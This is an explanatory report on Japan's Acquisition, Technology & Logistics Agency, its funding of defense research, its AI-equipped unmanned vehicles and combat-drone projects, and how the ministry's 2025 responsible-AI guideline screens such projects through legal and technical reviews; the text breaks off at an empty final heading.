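# Japan's Acquisition, Technology &amp; Logistics Agency and its defense AI guideline

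## The agency and how it funds research

The Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency (防衛装備庁, or ATLA) is the part of Japan's Ministry of Defense that develops and buys equipment for the armed forces. It opened in October 2015. Its engineers run laboratories and test ranges, and its contract officers deal with manufacturers. It also pays universities, institutes and companies for research that might be useful in defense years from now.

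Some of the equipment now contains AI, and on 6 June 2025 the ministry issued its first rules for developing such equipment, the "Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development of AI-Equipped Defense ..." (the Guideline). The ministry had promised such a guideline eleven months earlier, in a broader 2024 policy on AI, and people often misdate the Guideline to that year.

Japan's armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), have ground, maritime and air branches. The Japan Ministry of Defense's *令和９年度概算要求の概要*, the August 2026 outline of its budget request for fiscal 2027, lists about 247,000 authorized SDF posts. Like all armed forces, the SDF must obey international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians (distinction), hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the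 military gain (proportionality), and take feasible steps to spare civilians (precaution). These rules are hard to apply to lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). States have never agreed on a definition of LAWS, but the term roughly means weapons that select and attack people without a human making the decision.

### One agency out of several

Before 2015, no single office followed a piece of equipment throughout its life. The Technical Research and Development Institute did the research and specified the prototypes. The staff offices of the three services specified what went into production, the Equipment Procurement and Construction Office did the central buying, and a finance and equipment bureau at ministry headquarters did some of the work. ATLA cites this division of work as the reason for the merger. A project manager, with a team of civilians and uniformed officers, can now follow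 a system from first concept to disposal and weigh performance, cost and schedule together. The new agency also took charge of transferring equipment abroad, which the cabinet had made easier in April 2014. Transfers since then have included training aircraft and radars for the Philippines.

The agency is small for what it does. Jiji Press' *防衛装備庁、大幅増員要求へ 最先端技術の開発強化* (2021), a news report on a planned increase in staff, lists 1,780 posts when the agency opened, 407 of them for uniformed officers, and 1,820 in 2021. The ministry then planned to request more than 100 additional posts. ATLA's *2025 採用パンフレット* (2024), a recruitment brochure, gives a staff of about 1,850 in February 2024, so either the ministry got far fewer posts than it wanted or it had trouble filling them. The ministry's latest figure for uniformed staff is 406, almost unchanged in a decade, so the growth has been in civilian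 staff.

A civilian also runs it. According to ATLA's *Biography* of its commissioner, Manabu Imakyurei took the post in August 2026, after a career in defense policy that began in 1991 and a spell as president of the National Institute for Defense Studies, the ministry's research and teaching institute. Under the commissioner come a vice-commissioner who doubles as chief technology officer, four directors-general for joint, ground, naval and air systems, a secretariat and five departments. ATLA divides the work among the departments like this:

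- Equipment Policy looks after the industrial base, exports and international cooperation.
- Project Management follows each major system through its life.
- Technology Strategy chooses the priority fields for research and oversees the investment in them.
- Procurement Management writes the rules for bidding, pricing and inspection.
- Procurement Operations does the actual buying.

The agency also has five research centers. Three of them cover air, ground and naval systems. A fourth, recently renamed, works on electronics, information and communications, and the fifth is the Defense Innovation Science and Technology Institute (DISTI), described below. Large trials take place at three test centers, in Chitose, Shimokita and Gifu.

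ATLA is funded from the defense budget. The Japan Ministry of Finance's *令和８年度防衛関係予算のポイント* (2025), a summary of the government draft, lists that budget at 9.0353 trillion yen for fiscal 2026. Most of it goes to things other than research. In 2021, when the total was much lower, Jiji reported that the Defense Ministry would seek about 300 billion yen for research and development the following year, an increase of about 40%.

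### From an idea to a purchase

Suppose a university group thinks it can build a far more sensitive magnetic sensor, of the kind a navy would use to find submarines. ATLA's basic research program could fund the work at this stage. ATLA sets the themes, outside experts judge the proposals, and the group is free to publish its findings.

If the result looks promising, ATLA can develop it further through what the ministry calls bridging research, which moves the results of publicly funded science and civilian technology toward use in equipment. The agency's own research centers get involved at about this stage. Their work ranges from surveying new technology to removing technical risks and testing. The Department of Technology Strategy plans the research and prepares its budget request, so a good sensor may wait a long time if the department has not made its field a priority.

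The next step is a prototype. ATLA writes the specification, which the old research institute used to write, and development officers in ATLA's secretariat handle the design and trial manufacture. The test centers then test the prototype. Chitose has a large wind tunnel and a rig for running engines in high-altitude conditions, Shimokita tests guns and explosives, and Gifu does flight tests.

ATLA no longer leads once equipment reaches production. In its chart of the whole process, the agency assigns the production specification to the staff office of the service concerned, and later changes to the ground, maritime and air material commands, with ATLA in a supporting role for both. The 2015 merger therefore combined management and buying in one agency but left the services with the main say over what they finally get. Once they have decided, Procurement Operations estimates a fair price,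 signs the contract and checks that the company delivers. For equipment that Japan buys directly from the US government, the agency has kept a few staff in American cities to follow up on prices and shipments.

The defense budget funds each of these stages. The ministry submits its request in August, the cabinet settles a draft in December, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, votes on it. ATLA's March 2026 call for basic research proposals was conditional on the budget passing.

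### What changed in 2022 and 2023

On 16 December 2022 the cabinet adopted three documents that still govern ATLA's work: the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program, which sets out what the SDF will acquire. The National Defense Strategy contains the important idea for ATLA. Slides from the Japan Ministry of Defense (2026) quote its heading on the defense production and technology base "as Defense Capabilities Themselves". On this view, a factory or laboratory is part of the country's defenses, just as a ship is, and the state has a reason to keep it running even when the market would not. In line with this view, Gen Nakatani, then defense minister, said in October 2025 that ATLA's role had become "even more important", as Australian Defence Magazine's *Eyes on Asia* (2025) reported.

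The ministry turned the strategy into a research policy six months after the cabinet decision. The Japan Ministry of Defense's *Defense Technology Guideline 2023* (2023), a separate document from the AI Guideline of 2025, replaced the Defense Technology Strategy of fiscal 2016, the medium-to-long-term technology estimates that accompanied it, and a research and development vision from fiscal 2019. The guideline starts from the ministry's concern that Japan might fail to defend itself if it only kept improving its tanks, ships and fighters step by step for a war between regular armies. The ministry pointed to drones in Ukraine, and to deepfakes and disinformation.

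Two changes followed, the first of which was a push for speed. The ministry wants troops to have some equipment by fiscal 2027 and more within about ten years. To meet those dates it introduced "trial fielding", in which a unit receives a prototype good enough for real use early on, and the prototype is then redesigned based on the unit's reports. This makes the distinction between prototype and production less clear than it was in the older process. It also means that an immature system may reach its users sooner, which matters when the system contains AI.

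The other change is that the ministry began looking outside for ideas. It conceded that its research spending is a small part of what the government spends on science. Mishima (2021), *防衛装備庁における先進的な民生技術の積極的な活用*, a set of slides by ATLA's then chief technology officer on using civilian technology, had put the share at only about 3% of some 4 trillion yen. The slides had also noted that civilian investment in AI, robotics and quantum technology was large and progress fast. The ministry therefore listed twelve capabilities it wanted and invited outsiders to help. Automation and autonomy, intended to spare soldiers and civilians harm and work, came first on the list. Others, such as processing vast amounts of information instantly, depend heavily on AI, though their descriptions don't mention it.

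The defense ministry has since begun to draw on research funded by other ministries. Each year officials compare civilian projects with a list of technologies that the defense ministry needs, and certify the ones that fit. The projects stay with the ministries that run them, while the defense ministry follows the results and looks for anything worth developing. The Cabinet Secretariat's *総合的な防衛体制の強化に資する取組について（研究開発）*, a paper on research that strengthens national defense, lists 49 such projects in sensing for fiscal 2026 (65 billion yen), 18 in energy (34.7 billion) and 23 in computing (30.1 billion). Those three fields alone come to about 130 billion yen. Most of the work would presumably go ahead anyway, so this total is not a measure of military spending, but the arrangement lets the defense ministry follow much more research than it can fund itself.

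### The dispute with the universities

What the ministry does buy from universities, it buys mainly through the Security Technology Research Promotion Program, which began in 2015. (Its official English name is the Innovative Science & Technology Initiative for Security.) The program pays for basic research, especially in niches that private investors ignore. The budget figures in ATLA's *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026), a briefing for applicants, show a sudden change of scale:

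| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 |
| 2016 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 11.0 |
| 2018 | 10.1 |
| 2019 | 10.1 |
| 2020 | 9.5 |
| 2021 | 10.1 |

The eighteenfold jump in 2017 came as Japanese academia was forming its position on the program. In March of that year the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, issued a statement on research for military security. In it, the Council reaffirmed its 1950 and 1967 declarations against research for war. It also criticized the program, saying that the ministry was funding research with a view to future equipment and that its officials would oversee the progress of projects, so the government would intervene too much in the work. The Council had no power to forbid applications, but it asked universities to set up their own reviews of whether such research was appropriate.

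The ministry responds by pointing to the program's rules, under which outside experts choose the projects, ministry staff do not interfere in the content of the research, and the ministry places no limits on publication. It also says it hopes civilian industry will use the results. These rules largely address concerns about interference. They do less to answer scientists who object to the purpose of the funding, because ATLA still chooses the research themes with defense in mind.

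Many universities stayed away in the years around the statement, but their applications have risen again since about 2023. The program now has two forms, according to ATLA's *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度（補助事業） 公募要領* (2026), the call for grant applications. ATLA commissions the research under the older form, and under the other it gives a grant toward a project that remains the institution's own. The grant may be more acceptable to a university worried about working for the military.

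### DISTI and riskier research

In October 2024 ATLA opened a research institute, DISTI, in an office tower in Tokyo's Ebisu district, away from the ministry's compound. Okamura's *防衛装備庁 様 『防衛イノベーション科学技術研究所』*, an account by the company that furnished the office, describes a space with café seating where officials and outside researchers can mix. The institute follows an American model. The head of ATLA's technology strategy department gave a talk about it, and the title listed in the program published by DRONE.jp calls it a "Japanese DARPA", followed by a question mark in brackets. DARPA is the US defense agency that funds research with a high chance of failure but large benefits if it succeeds.

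Unlike DARPA, which is an agency in its own right, DISTI is one of five research centers inside ATLA. But it has borrowed DARPA's main device, the program manager. For part of what it calls breakthrough research, the ministry hires managers from outside and lets them pursue their own ideas, rather than starting, as is usual, from a need the services have already stated. In a second strand, which the ministry calls "spin-on", DISTI combines technology that companies already have into something the SDF can use quickly. The institute also has a think tank that studies where science is heading, and it runs the basic research program described above.

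### Suppliers and the 2027 request

A number of Japanese firms have left the defense business, and good research is of little use to the SDF if no company will make the product. Under a 2023 law on the defense production and technology base, a supplier of important equipment can submit a plan to secure its parts, streamline its production, improve its cyber security or take over the work of a firm that is leaving. The Ministry of Defense can pay for the plan once the minister approves it. As a last resort, the state may acquire a plant and have a company operate it. The ministry wants 53.9 billion yen for a wider range of supplier support under the law in fiscal 2027.

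The same request would change ATLA's surroundings a good deal. The ministry proposes a new corporation, under guaranteed state influence, to handle support for domestic production, exports and innovation together. It wants a new scheme for owning factories that private firms would run, for important equipment with no civilian market, and another for investing in defense companies that merge or reorganize. ATLA itself would get a stronger structure for supply chains, for AI and unmanned equipment and for work with startups, plus an office for satellite development. On the research side the plans are these (several of the names are provisional):

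| Scheme | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| Defense research base | Secure facilities and staff at national institutes and universities, in fields that matter most for defense |
| Problem-solving research | Outside answers to technical needs that the ministry publishes |
| Transformative research program | One ambitious goal, pursued across several fields from basic research to demonstration |
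| Defense-tech SBIR (small business innovation research) | Short contracts with several startups at once, with troops testing and firms revising |
| Startup investment | State money in funds that back defense startups |
| Bridging research | Turning publicly funded and civilian research into equipment |
| Breakthrough research | Projects under outside program managers, and fast use of civilian technology |

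Only bridging research has a figure, 15 billion yen. The rest are "item requests", which in Japanese budgeting let a ministry name a project in August and set the sum later. The ministry gave amounts for what falls under the current Defense Buildup Program, about 9 trillion yen in outlays, and left open whatever might depend on the program's successor. In August 2026 the government was revising all three of the 2022 documents and had promised to finish within the year. It intended to set the missing sums in budget talks based on the revised documents, so the request shows which institutions the ministry wants but not how large they would be.

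## The AI and unmanned systems the agency develops

The Japan Ministry of Defense issued the Guideline with a few slides explaining why it needed one. The slides, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), illustrate the agency's work with four research projects: an unmanned surface vessel (USV), an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV), a system of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) and AI for unmanned aircraft. By then the underwater vehicle had been to sea, and work on the ground vehicles had barely begun.

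### The surface vessel and the underwater vehicle

ATLA's USV is a stealthy vessel meant to support crewed warships. It would carry interchangeable modules with surveillance equipment or anti-ship missiles, depending on the mission. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is designing and building it. Shephard's *Japanese navy bets on autonomous technology for the future* (2025) gives its size as 40 meters and about 300 tonnes. In a 2023 evaluation, the ministry put the cost of the prototype at about 24.5 billion yen, not counting trials from fiscal 2026 to 2030.

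The uncrewed vessel has to cross open sea by itself, stay steady in rough weather and cope with breakdowns. It also has to detect approaching threats, dive to avoid them, and judge from its surroundings when it can safely surface. The evaluation doesn't specify which of these functions need machine learning and which need only ordinary automation. People on shore can take over the navigation from a "remote bridge", by satellite according to Naval News' *Here are Some of the Future Naval Systems Japan is Working On*. They also operate the mission modules remotely, which would presumably include firing the missiles. When the ministry approved the research, it knew of no similar vessel anywhere. The trials that could show whether the vessel can dive as intended were not due to start until fiscal 2026.

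Remote control is hardly an option for the UUV. In *オープンイノベーションでUUV技術の未来を切り拓く*, a talk from ATLA's test site at Iwakuni, 伊藤 (Ito) explains that light and radio waves travel only a very short way under water, and that sound carries little data. A vehicle that spends a week to a month on its own must therefore find its way, judge what is around it and handle its own faults. People can set the mission and read the reports, but they can't supervise much during the mission. ATLA worked on this from fiscal 2019 to 2024, at a cost of 5.9 billion yen according to a ministry project summary.

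The result is a battery-powered vehicle 10 meters long, or about 16 meters with an extra payload section. *DSEI Japan 2025*, a report from an arms fair (Majumdar, 2025), cites a Mitsubishi Heavy official who said the shorter version can stay out for seven days and the longer one for more. The navy was already testing the longer one. The Naval Systems Research Center's *大型UUV研究の進展* describes sea trials of long runs and of placing equipment underwater. It is harder to tell how well the vehicle did, since the official would not even give its range or depth. The one known weakness is in the learning method the vehicle uses to tune its own steering controls. Outside reviewers for the Japan Ministry of Defense thought, at the end of basic design, that this method could still improve.

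ATLA has since been working on a surveillance module, for about 4.1 billion yen, with trials planned from fiscal 2026 to 2028. Its cameras and radio receivers would watch passing ships, and software would tell warships from merchant and fishing boats. The vehicle would then approach, keep away or dive, and report what it had seen. In its August 2026 budget request, the ministry also asked for research on modules that would let UUVs launch long-range missiles and attack targets on and below the surface, but it did not yet name a sum. Unlike with the USV, a person on shore could not easily confirm a shot from an armed UUV.

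### Ground vehicles

The UGV project has the lowest known cost of the four, about 1.4 billion yen for fiscal 2025 to 2027. The vehicles would gather information, stand guard, carry supplies and wounded soldiers, and destroy enemy UGVs. According to the ministry's 2024 evaluation, foreign models could already follow a leader or operate by remote control, but they could not yet work among soldiers where friendly and enemy forces mix. ATLA wants vehicles that can coordinate their movements with the people around them without hurting them.

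The evaluation also calls for "semi-autonomous" delivery of fire, in which the vehicle would search for, identify, prioritize and lock on to targets on an operator's instructions. These steps do not include pulling the trigger, so a person would presumably do that, though the ministry did not say so explicitly.

Few results have appeared so far. In April 2026 the startup Araya reported a successful proof of concept for an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) that tracks targets by itself. Bell, in *ADM Eyes on Asia*, describes the work as a three-month study under ATLA's ground research center, worth 62 million yen. Mitsubishi Heavy has a contract to deliver a semi-autonomous system by April 2028, according to Defence Blog's *Japan’s secret UGV test* (2026). The same article shows a black minivan covered in sensors near a live-fire exercise at Mount Fuji in June 2026, but nobody has confirmed what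 it was.

Two larger projects run alongside this one. The first, costing about 6.8 billion yen, is research on unmanned combat vehicles. Its tracked vehicles drive themselves over rough ground, and software suggests to the operator how to divide fire among them. The second, a newer project costing about 8.7 billion yen and running to fiscal 2030, would pair off-road vehicles with drones that take off from and land on them. It would also use startups' civilian technology and reduce the computing power that self-driving needs.

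### Teaching a drone to fight

The aircraft project comes closest to replacing a person's judgment in combat. ATLA's researchers want an AI that makes decisions in air combat at least as well as a pilot. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program fights many simulated battles and learns which actions lead to good results. According to ATLA's November 2025 presentation *航空装備研究所における戦闘支援AIの実現に向けた研究の現在*, this method suits problems where the right move isn't obvious at the time but its quality becomes clear later. Air combat is harder than Go in one respect, because a Go program has complete information about the board, while an aircraft's sensors miss some things and measure others wrongly.

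The researchers also run contests to get ideas from the public. They give out a simplified combat simulator, let people submit programs that fight in it, and ask the winners how they did it. The first contest, in early 2022, drew 569 participants. The fourth had about 1,700 by November 2025. In that contest, each side had to use four fighters to protect one aircraft.

To make the AI easier to understand, ATLA divides it into levels. One level decides the team's plan, and others decide how each aircraft moves. Below them, one part flies the aircraft while another operates the radar and fires. The AI would also give reasons for its behavior, such as that it was trying to come around from the north, so a human pilot could take them into account when planning. The presentation doesn't show whether that pilot, or anyone else, would have to approve a shot.

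The designers cannot predict everything the AI will do, so ATLA adds a safety device that monitors the drone throughout the flight. If the AI is about to do something dangerous, such as fly into the ground, the device disconnects it and hands control to a simpler program that engineers have already checked for reliability. Intervening too readily would keep the AI from doing its job, but waiting too long might not leave time to prevent a crash. The device is designed to keep the flight safe, so a poor choice of target would not by itself trigger it.

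The AI needs testing in the air because the simulator leaves out factors such as wind. Mitsubishi Heavy is building the test aircraft, which has a common body and engine but wings that engineers can change for fighter or reconnaissance work. Under the plan in ATLA's 2024 slides on the project, one real drone would first fight one simulated opponent, followed by two against two. ATLA would then put a different company's AI in the same aircraft and compare how it behaves. The slides don't include a cost, but a separate project on teaming drones with fighters, also begun in fiscal 2022, had a budget of about 9.8 billion yen.

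The first flight of the AI-driven aircraft was due in November 2025, according to Army Recognition's *Japan to conduct first artificial intelligence-driven unmanned aircraft flight in 2025* (2024). That month, ATLA's researchers still described their flight tests as future work, so the evidence for the AI's skill came from simulation.

In October 2025 ATLA tested five small Subaru jet drones, which people in a helicopter controlled with tablets, as The Aviationist's *Japan Tests Subaru's Drones in MUM-T and Autonomous Flight Trials* (2025) reported. The drones flew in formation, and ATLA collected data on their routes and the operators' workload. Software worked out several routes to a goal and picked the best one that avoided obstacles, but AI was expected only in later tests, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *ADM Eyes on Asia* (2025). Mitsubishi Heavy had already flown drones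 with AI in a project of its own. FlightGlobal reported that in November and December 2025 two of its 20-kilogram drones tracked a virtual aircraft using autonomy the company had developed with American software, though this was still far from combat between full-sized aircraft.

### The fighter and its companion

Much of this research leads toward the fighter that Japan, the United Kingdom and Italy are developing together in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). Japan wants the first of these fighters in service by fiscal 2035. It also wants a drone to accompany the fighter from the start, to make up for its neighbors' larger air forces and to take risks that would be unacceptable with a pilot on board.

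The drone is at a much earlier stage. Concept design runs from fiscal 2026 to 2028, and the ministry asked for 4.9 billion yen for the first year. In its August 2025 evaluation, the ministry declined to estimate the total cost, partly to avoid weakening its negotiating position with possible foreign partners. ATLA had already paid Boeing's Japanese subsidiary about 155 million yen for simulations, under a contract that Asian Military Review's *Boeing Japan Secures ATLA Contract for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Simulations* dates to October 2024.

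For fiscal 2027, the ministry has requested 9.7 billion yen for the drone and 234 billion yen for the fighter, each plus an amount not yet specified. Part of the fighter money would go to the three countries' joint organization for the design of the airframe, engine and electronics, and the rest would fund domestic tests of Japanese technology. The request describes a drone that "judges autonomously" in cooperation with the fighter and has functions for deception and electronic warfare.

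It is unclear how much the drone would decide for itself, because its concept design isn't finished. According to the 2025 evaluation, a pilot busy flying a fighter can't also steer a drone, so the drone has to understand the situation and choose its own actions. That might mean only deciding where to fly and when to jam a radar. But the evaluation also mentions "various" kinds of combat, and the Defense Science and Technology Board's *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (2026) describes drones of this class as making attack decisions autonomously. The board advises the ministry but does not speak for it, as its report notes.

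The United States has already flown such drones and aims to field them by 2030, while Japan was still studying concepts and building prototypes in April 2026. To help Japan catch up, the board recommends developing the airframe and the AI as separate modules, so that Japan can add new AI from companies without redesigning the aircraft.

### Work with allies

Some of the AI may come from joint research with the United States. The two defense ministries signed the arrangement on 22 December 2023, as the Japan Ministry of Defense's *防衛省及び米国防省による「無人航空機へ適用するAI技術に係る日米共同研究」に関する事業取決めの署名について* (2023) confirms. The research covers AI that decides what a drone should do, and both sides expect to use the results in drones that fly with Japan's next fighter. The U.S. Air Force's *Japan MoD, US DoD sign joint agreement for AI, UAS research* calls the project Overwhelming Response through Collaborative Autonomy.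 A September 2025 memorandum on defense innovation, which The Aviationist connects with the research, came almost two years after the signing and mainly concerns startups and commercial technology. In 2025 ATLA listed the research as ongoing, without reporting a result.

Australia joined a broader effort in May 2024, when its defense minister signed an arrangement with his Japanese and U.S. counterparts to explore joint work on fighter drones, autonomous systems and composite materials (Sherman, 2024, *U.S., Japan, Australia eye potential collaborative combat aircraft and more*).

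This is separate from AUKUS, the partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose "Pillar II" covers advanced technology. In September 2024 the AUKUS leaders named maritime autonomy as the first field in which they might work with Japan, and Japanese personnel observed the partners' trials in Australia that autumn. ATLA could learn a lot from watching the trials, but not whether Japanese vehicles would work with the partners' systems.

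### Buying drones in the meantime

ATLA's own projects take years, and the SDF wants large numbers of drones soon, so it is buying most of what it needs for SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense), a plan to defend the coast with layers of unmanned air, surface and underwater systems. According to ministry slides from March 2026, the fiscal 2026 draft budget includes 100.1 billion yen for SHIELD, and the ministry aims to have it in place during fiscal 2027. Army Recognition's *Japan FY2026 Defense Budget Positions SHIELD Drones as Core Pillar* gives 128.7 billion yen, probably from the ministry's earlier request.

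The ground forces would get three types of small attack drone. The first hits vehicles and soldiers at short range, the second flies farther with a heavier charge, and the third reaches targets up to about 100 kilometers away. Other drones would scout for them or defend radar sites against enemy drones. The request for fiscal 2027 continues the buying:

| Item in the request | Purpose of the money | Billion yen |
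|---|---|---|
| MQ-9B long-endurance drones (17) | Purchase | 292.2 |
| Small attack drones, three types | Purchase | 36.3 |
| Drones that gather target information | Purchase | 11.3 |
| Interceptor drones | Purchase | 7.6 |
| Companion drone for the fighter | Research and development | 9.7 |
| Small general-purpose UGV | Development | 9.5 |

These are contract values, so the ministry would pay part of them in later years. Every item except the target-information drones also has an additional, unspecified amount.

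An ATLA project worth about 2.5 billion yen would improve the small attack drones Japan is buying by letting several of them work as a group. Each drone would make its own decisions and share data with the others while searching for, identifying and destroying boats and light armored vehicles around islands. Prototype work runs from fiscal 2026 to 2028.

The Defense Science and Technology Board thinks production matters more than clever technology for cheap drones. It found no fatal gap between Japan and other countries in basic functions such as autonomous navigation, though it credits the United States and China with a lead in controlling swarms and identifying targets. Drawing on the war in Ukraine, the board argues that an army can make up for weaker technology by updating its software quickly and using its drones well. Neither makes up for a shortage of drones, and Japan's industrial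 base for mass production is weak. The board wants the state to help civilian manufacturers expand their production lines in peacetime and to arrange supplies from allies.

### Command software and scattered research

The ministry faces a similar choice over software for the joint operations command, which has directed all three services since March 2025. The ministry wants the software to combine data from many sources, display the situation and help select targets. In its August 2026 request, it proposes starting with existing foreign technology, for speed, while strengthening Japanese technology. It does not give a sum or name a supplier. A second new system, the "AI Orchestrator", would manage several AI models at once and choose among them based on how difficult and how secret a task is.

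Four months earlier the board had recommended a Japanese system, arguing that command software is central to national defense decisions and so should be developed and maintained at home. The board still admired the American approach. It described how Lattice, a system from the US company Anduril, builds a shared picture from many sensors, proposes targets and passes the commander's decision to the weapons, and how US units improve such software by using it. Japan has less experience to build on. The Joint Staff and Mitsubishi Heavy began work on new command software in fiscal 2024, but the services were not due to try it until after it entered operation at the end of fiscal 2026. Starting with a foreign system would give Japanese commanders practice sooner, though it could also leave them dependent on the supplier if the domestic system comes late.

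The board also found that the ministry's AI research was scattered among too many bodies, even though the ministry has a team to promote AI. ATLA's own projects partly support this finding. The naval center works on the UUV, the ground center on UGVs and the air center on combat AI, while a development office in the secretariat handles the aircraft that will test it. Some of this division makes sense, because a vehicle cut off from radio under water has different needs from one driving among soldiers. But all these offices have to check that an AI trained on simulated or limited data still works in real conditions, and they would benefit from working on that together.

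## How the 2025 guideline screens an AI project

Defense Minister Gen Nakatani gave two reasons for the Guideline at a press conference on the day the ministry issued it. According to the ministry's transcript, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), he said it would help manage risk across all of the ministry's research and development. It would also let companies know what to expect if they joined a project, which he hoped would bring more AI into defense equipment.

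The ministry expects the people who plan and run its projects to comply with the Guideline, though it is not a law and they may adapt it to each project. The authoritative text is in Japanese. The ministry's English version, *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*, is a provisional translation that differs from the original in a few places.

### What it covers

The Guideline covers equipment from the first concept to the end of research and development, but not production or use. The ministry mainly has prototypes in mind, so a university doing basic research on magnetic sensors for ATLA would not normally have to go through the procedure.

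The ministry defines AI as machine learning software and programs, because such software takes its rules from data instead of from an engineer. Poor data can therefore lead to bad decisions, and people may be unable to see how the software reached them. The definition leaves out software with hand-written rules, so a sentry gun that an engineer programmed to fire at anything warmer than a set temperature would need no review under the Guideline, though it would still have to comply with international law. A project office therefore has to work out which functions of its system use machine learning. The ministry's own evaluation of the unmanned surface vessel did not specify this.

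### Sorting by risk

The first step is to check whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability, in the equipment or in the larger system it belongs to. If not, the equipment is low-risk. Otherwise, it goes to a legal and policy review. The ministry cancels systems that fail this review, so only those that pass are classified as "high-risk".

The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'*, which summarizes reports in two Japanese newspapers, describes the test differently. It defines high-risk weapons as those in which AI can identify a target and attack it immediately, and low-risk weapons as those in which human judgment plays a part in the attack. By that definition, software that picked targets for a human gunner would avoid both reviews. The ministry's wording would subject it to review, because its output affects what the gunner shoots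 at.

The ministry's test is therefore broader than the one reported in the press, but it is vague because the ministry doesn't define "affect". Software that steers a missile boat into range affects the attack in some sense, and so does software that predicts when a launcher will need a spare part. The text also doesn't specify who classifies projects, which matters because those labeled low-risk skip both reviews.

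### The legal and policy review

This review takes place before the project starts, when the equipment is only a concept. A ministry body that makes the overall decisions on AI-equipped systems asks the project office what the equipment would do and how troops would use it. The reviewers include legal experts and the responsible legal offices.

They look first at lawful use, which the ministry calls A-1, and ask five questions:

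- Does the concept include ways to avoid superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering?
- Can the equipment distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the former?
- Are there measures to prevent disproportionate attacks?
- Can troops take precautions at every stage, from choosing a target to attacking it?
- Would any other rule of international or domestic law make it impossible to use the equipment lawfully?

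The ministry acknowledges that these legal duties already apply to every weapon. It lists them because much of the international debate is about whether AI weapons can meet them. The standard in A-1 is modest. The Japanese original uses a double negative: the equipment must not be something for which compliance with the law cannot be ensured. This excludes weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but it does not exclude weapons, such as rifles, merely because somebody might misuse them.

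The other part, A-2, reflects Japan's policy on LAWS. Reviewers ask whether the concept allows for "an appropriate level of human judgment" and keeps the weapon within a responsible chain of human command. They also ask whether the project would produce a lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement".

On its own, the second of these questions rules out very little. Suppose a soldier launches a drone, marks an area on a map and tells it to attack any armored vehicle there. An hour later, the drone finds one and strikes it. The drone would pass because a person was clearly involved, but almost any weapon would pass on this basis, since somebody has to switch it on.

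Whether the drone passes A-2 as a whole depends on the question about human judgment. A strict reviewer could argue that nobody judged this particular attack, and a lenient one could reply that the soldier exercised judgment by choosing the area and the type of target. The ministry doesn't define "appropriate", so both readings fit the text. Leaving the word open has some merit, because a crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to decide, while a patrol watching a road may have an hour. But it also means that how strict A-2 is depends on who applies it. The ministry treats A-2 as its current policy and will consider revising it if international talks produce ideas that Japan wants to adopt.

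### The technical review

A concept that passes becomes a high-risk project, and ministry staff with expertise in AI then review whether the prototype can do what the concept described. They question the project office and consult outside experts when they see a need. These reviews take place at several points, including before the project starts, before design approval, before testing and before operational use. At the first review there is no prototype yet, so the staff can only judge the plans.

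Requirement B has seven conditions. The table's sample checks for B-2 to B-6 draw on tools in the Guideline's appendix, while those for B-1 and B-7 are illustrations.

| Condition | What the reviewers ask | A sample check |
|---|---|---|
| B-1 Human responsibility | Can the operator step in at the right time, and are the roles of operator and AI clear? | Time how long an operator takes to stop an attack |
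| B-2 Operator's understanding | Can operators learn how the system behaves, avoid relying on it too much and correct faults? | Give operators a nine-question test of their trust in the system |
| B-3 Fairness | Are there requirements for the data, and does bias stay within an acceptable level? | Compare the error rate across different parts of the data |
| B-4 Verifiability and transparency | Can someone later check the data, methods and algorithms, and is a named person accountable? | Write a standard description of each dataset and model |
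| B-5 Reliability and validity | Do the tests use several measures and realistic data, and is the system secure and easy to maintain? | Feed the model inputs designed to fool it |
| B-6 Safety | Does a safety mechanism reduce the risk of malfunction or a serious accident? | Run software that flags abnormal data |
| B-7 Legal compliance in use | Are there measures to keep operation within the law and internal rules? | Confirm that the weapon cannot fire outside the approved area |

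Some equipment would do well on one condition but still need work on another. The safety device on ATLA's combat drone, for example, would count toward B-6 but not B-1 or B-7, because it protects only the flight.

Under B-5 in the final list, reviewers ask whether the project has considered using realistic data from early development to the end of research and development. The Japanese appendix quotes a version of the question that also covers the effects of retraining the AI once it is in operation. The English translation has only the final wording. The part about retraining seems to have been dropped during drafting. It would have been useful because retraining can change how a system behaves after it has passed every test.

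The ministry cancels a project whose concept fails on law or policy, but the guideline specifies no penalty for a prototype that fails on B-1 to B-7. Presumably the office would have to fix the problem before moving on.

Low-risk projects skip both reviews. Their offices go through the B-1 to B-7 questions themselves, at ordinary progress meetings, much as they managed risk before the Guideline.

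For all projects, the ministry recommends involving as early as possible the units that will use, maintain or supply data for the equipment. It also suggests lending these units prototypes and using their experience to improve the design, which matches the "trial fielding" it adopted in 2023. The units take over managing the risk once testing has reduced it to a level they can handle.

### Tools from the Pentagon

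The appendix lists 14 tools that project offices can use to check Requirement B, all from the Responsible AI Toolkit of the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Most are free, open-source software. One warns when the data a system receives in the field starts to differ from its training data, another estimates the uncertainty of each of a model's answers, and a third simulates attacks on the model. The appendix also lists nine things to measure, such as processing speed and recovery from failure, and suggests searching a database of past AI incidents for problems that might recur.

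The tools all address conditions B-2 through B-6. None address human responsibility or legal compliance in use, the two conditions closest to the worry about autonomous weapons, and it is hard to see how software could settle either. Some of the fairness tools check for discrimination by race, gender or age. That could matter for a system that has to recognize civilians, but a model that identifies vehicles is more likely to fail because its training data included too few examples of, say, tractors in snow.

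It is unclear whether the US department still maintains the toolkit. The Guideline cites a guide from October 2023. The undated home page, Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, may be out of date, since it opens with a quotation from Kathleen Hicks as deputy secretary of defense, a post she left in January 2025. Many of the tools come from companies and universities and could remain available even if the toolkit does not. A project office would still need to check that each tool works with current AI before relying on its results.

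### One vehicle with two tasks

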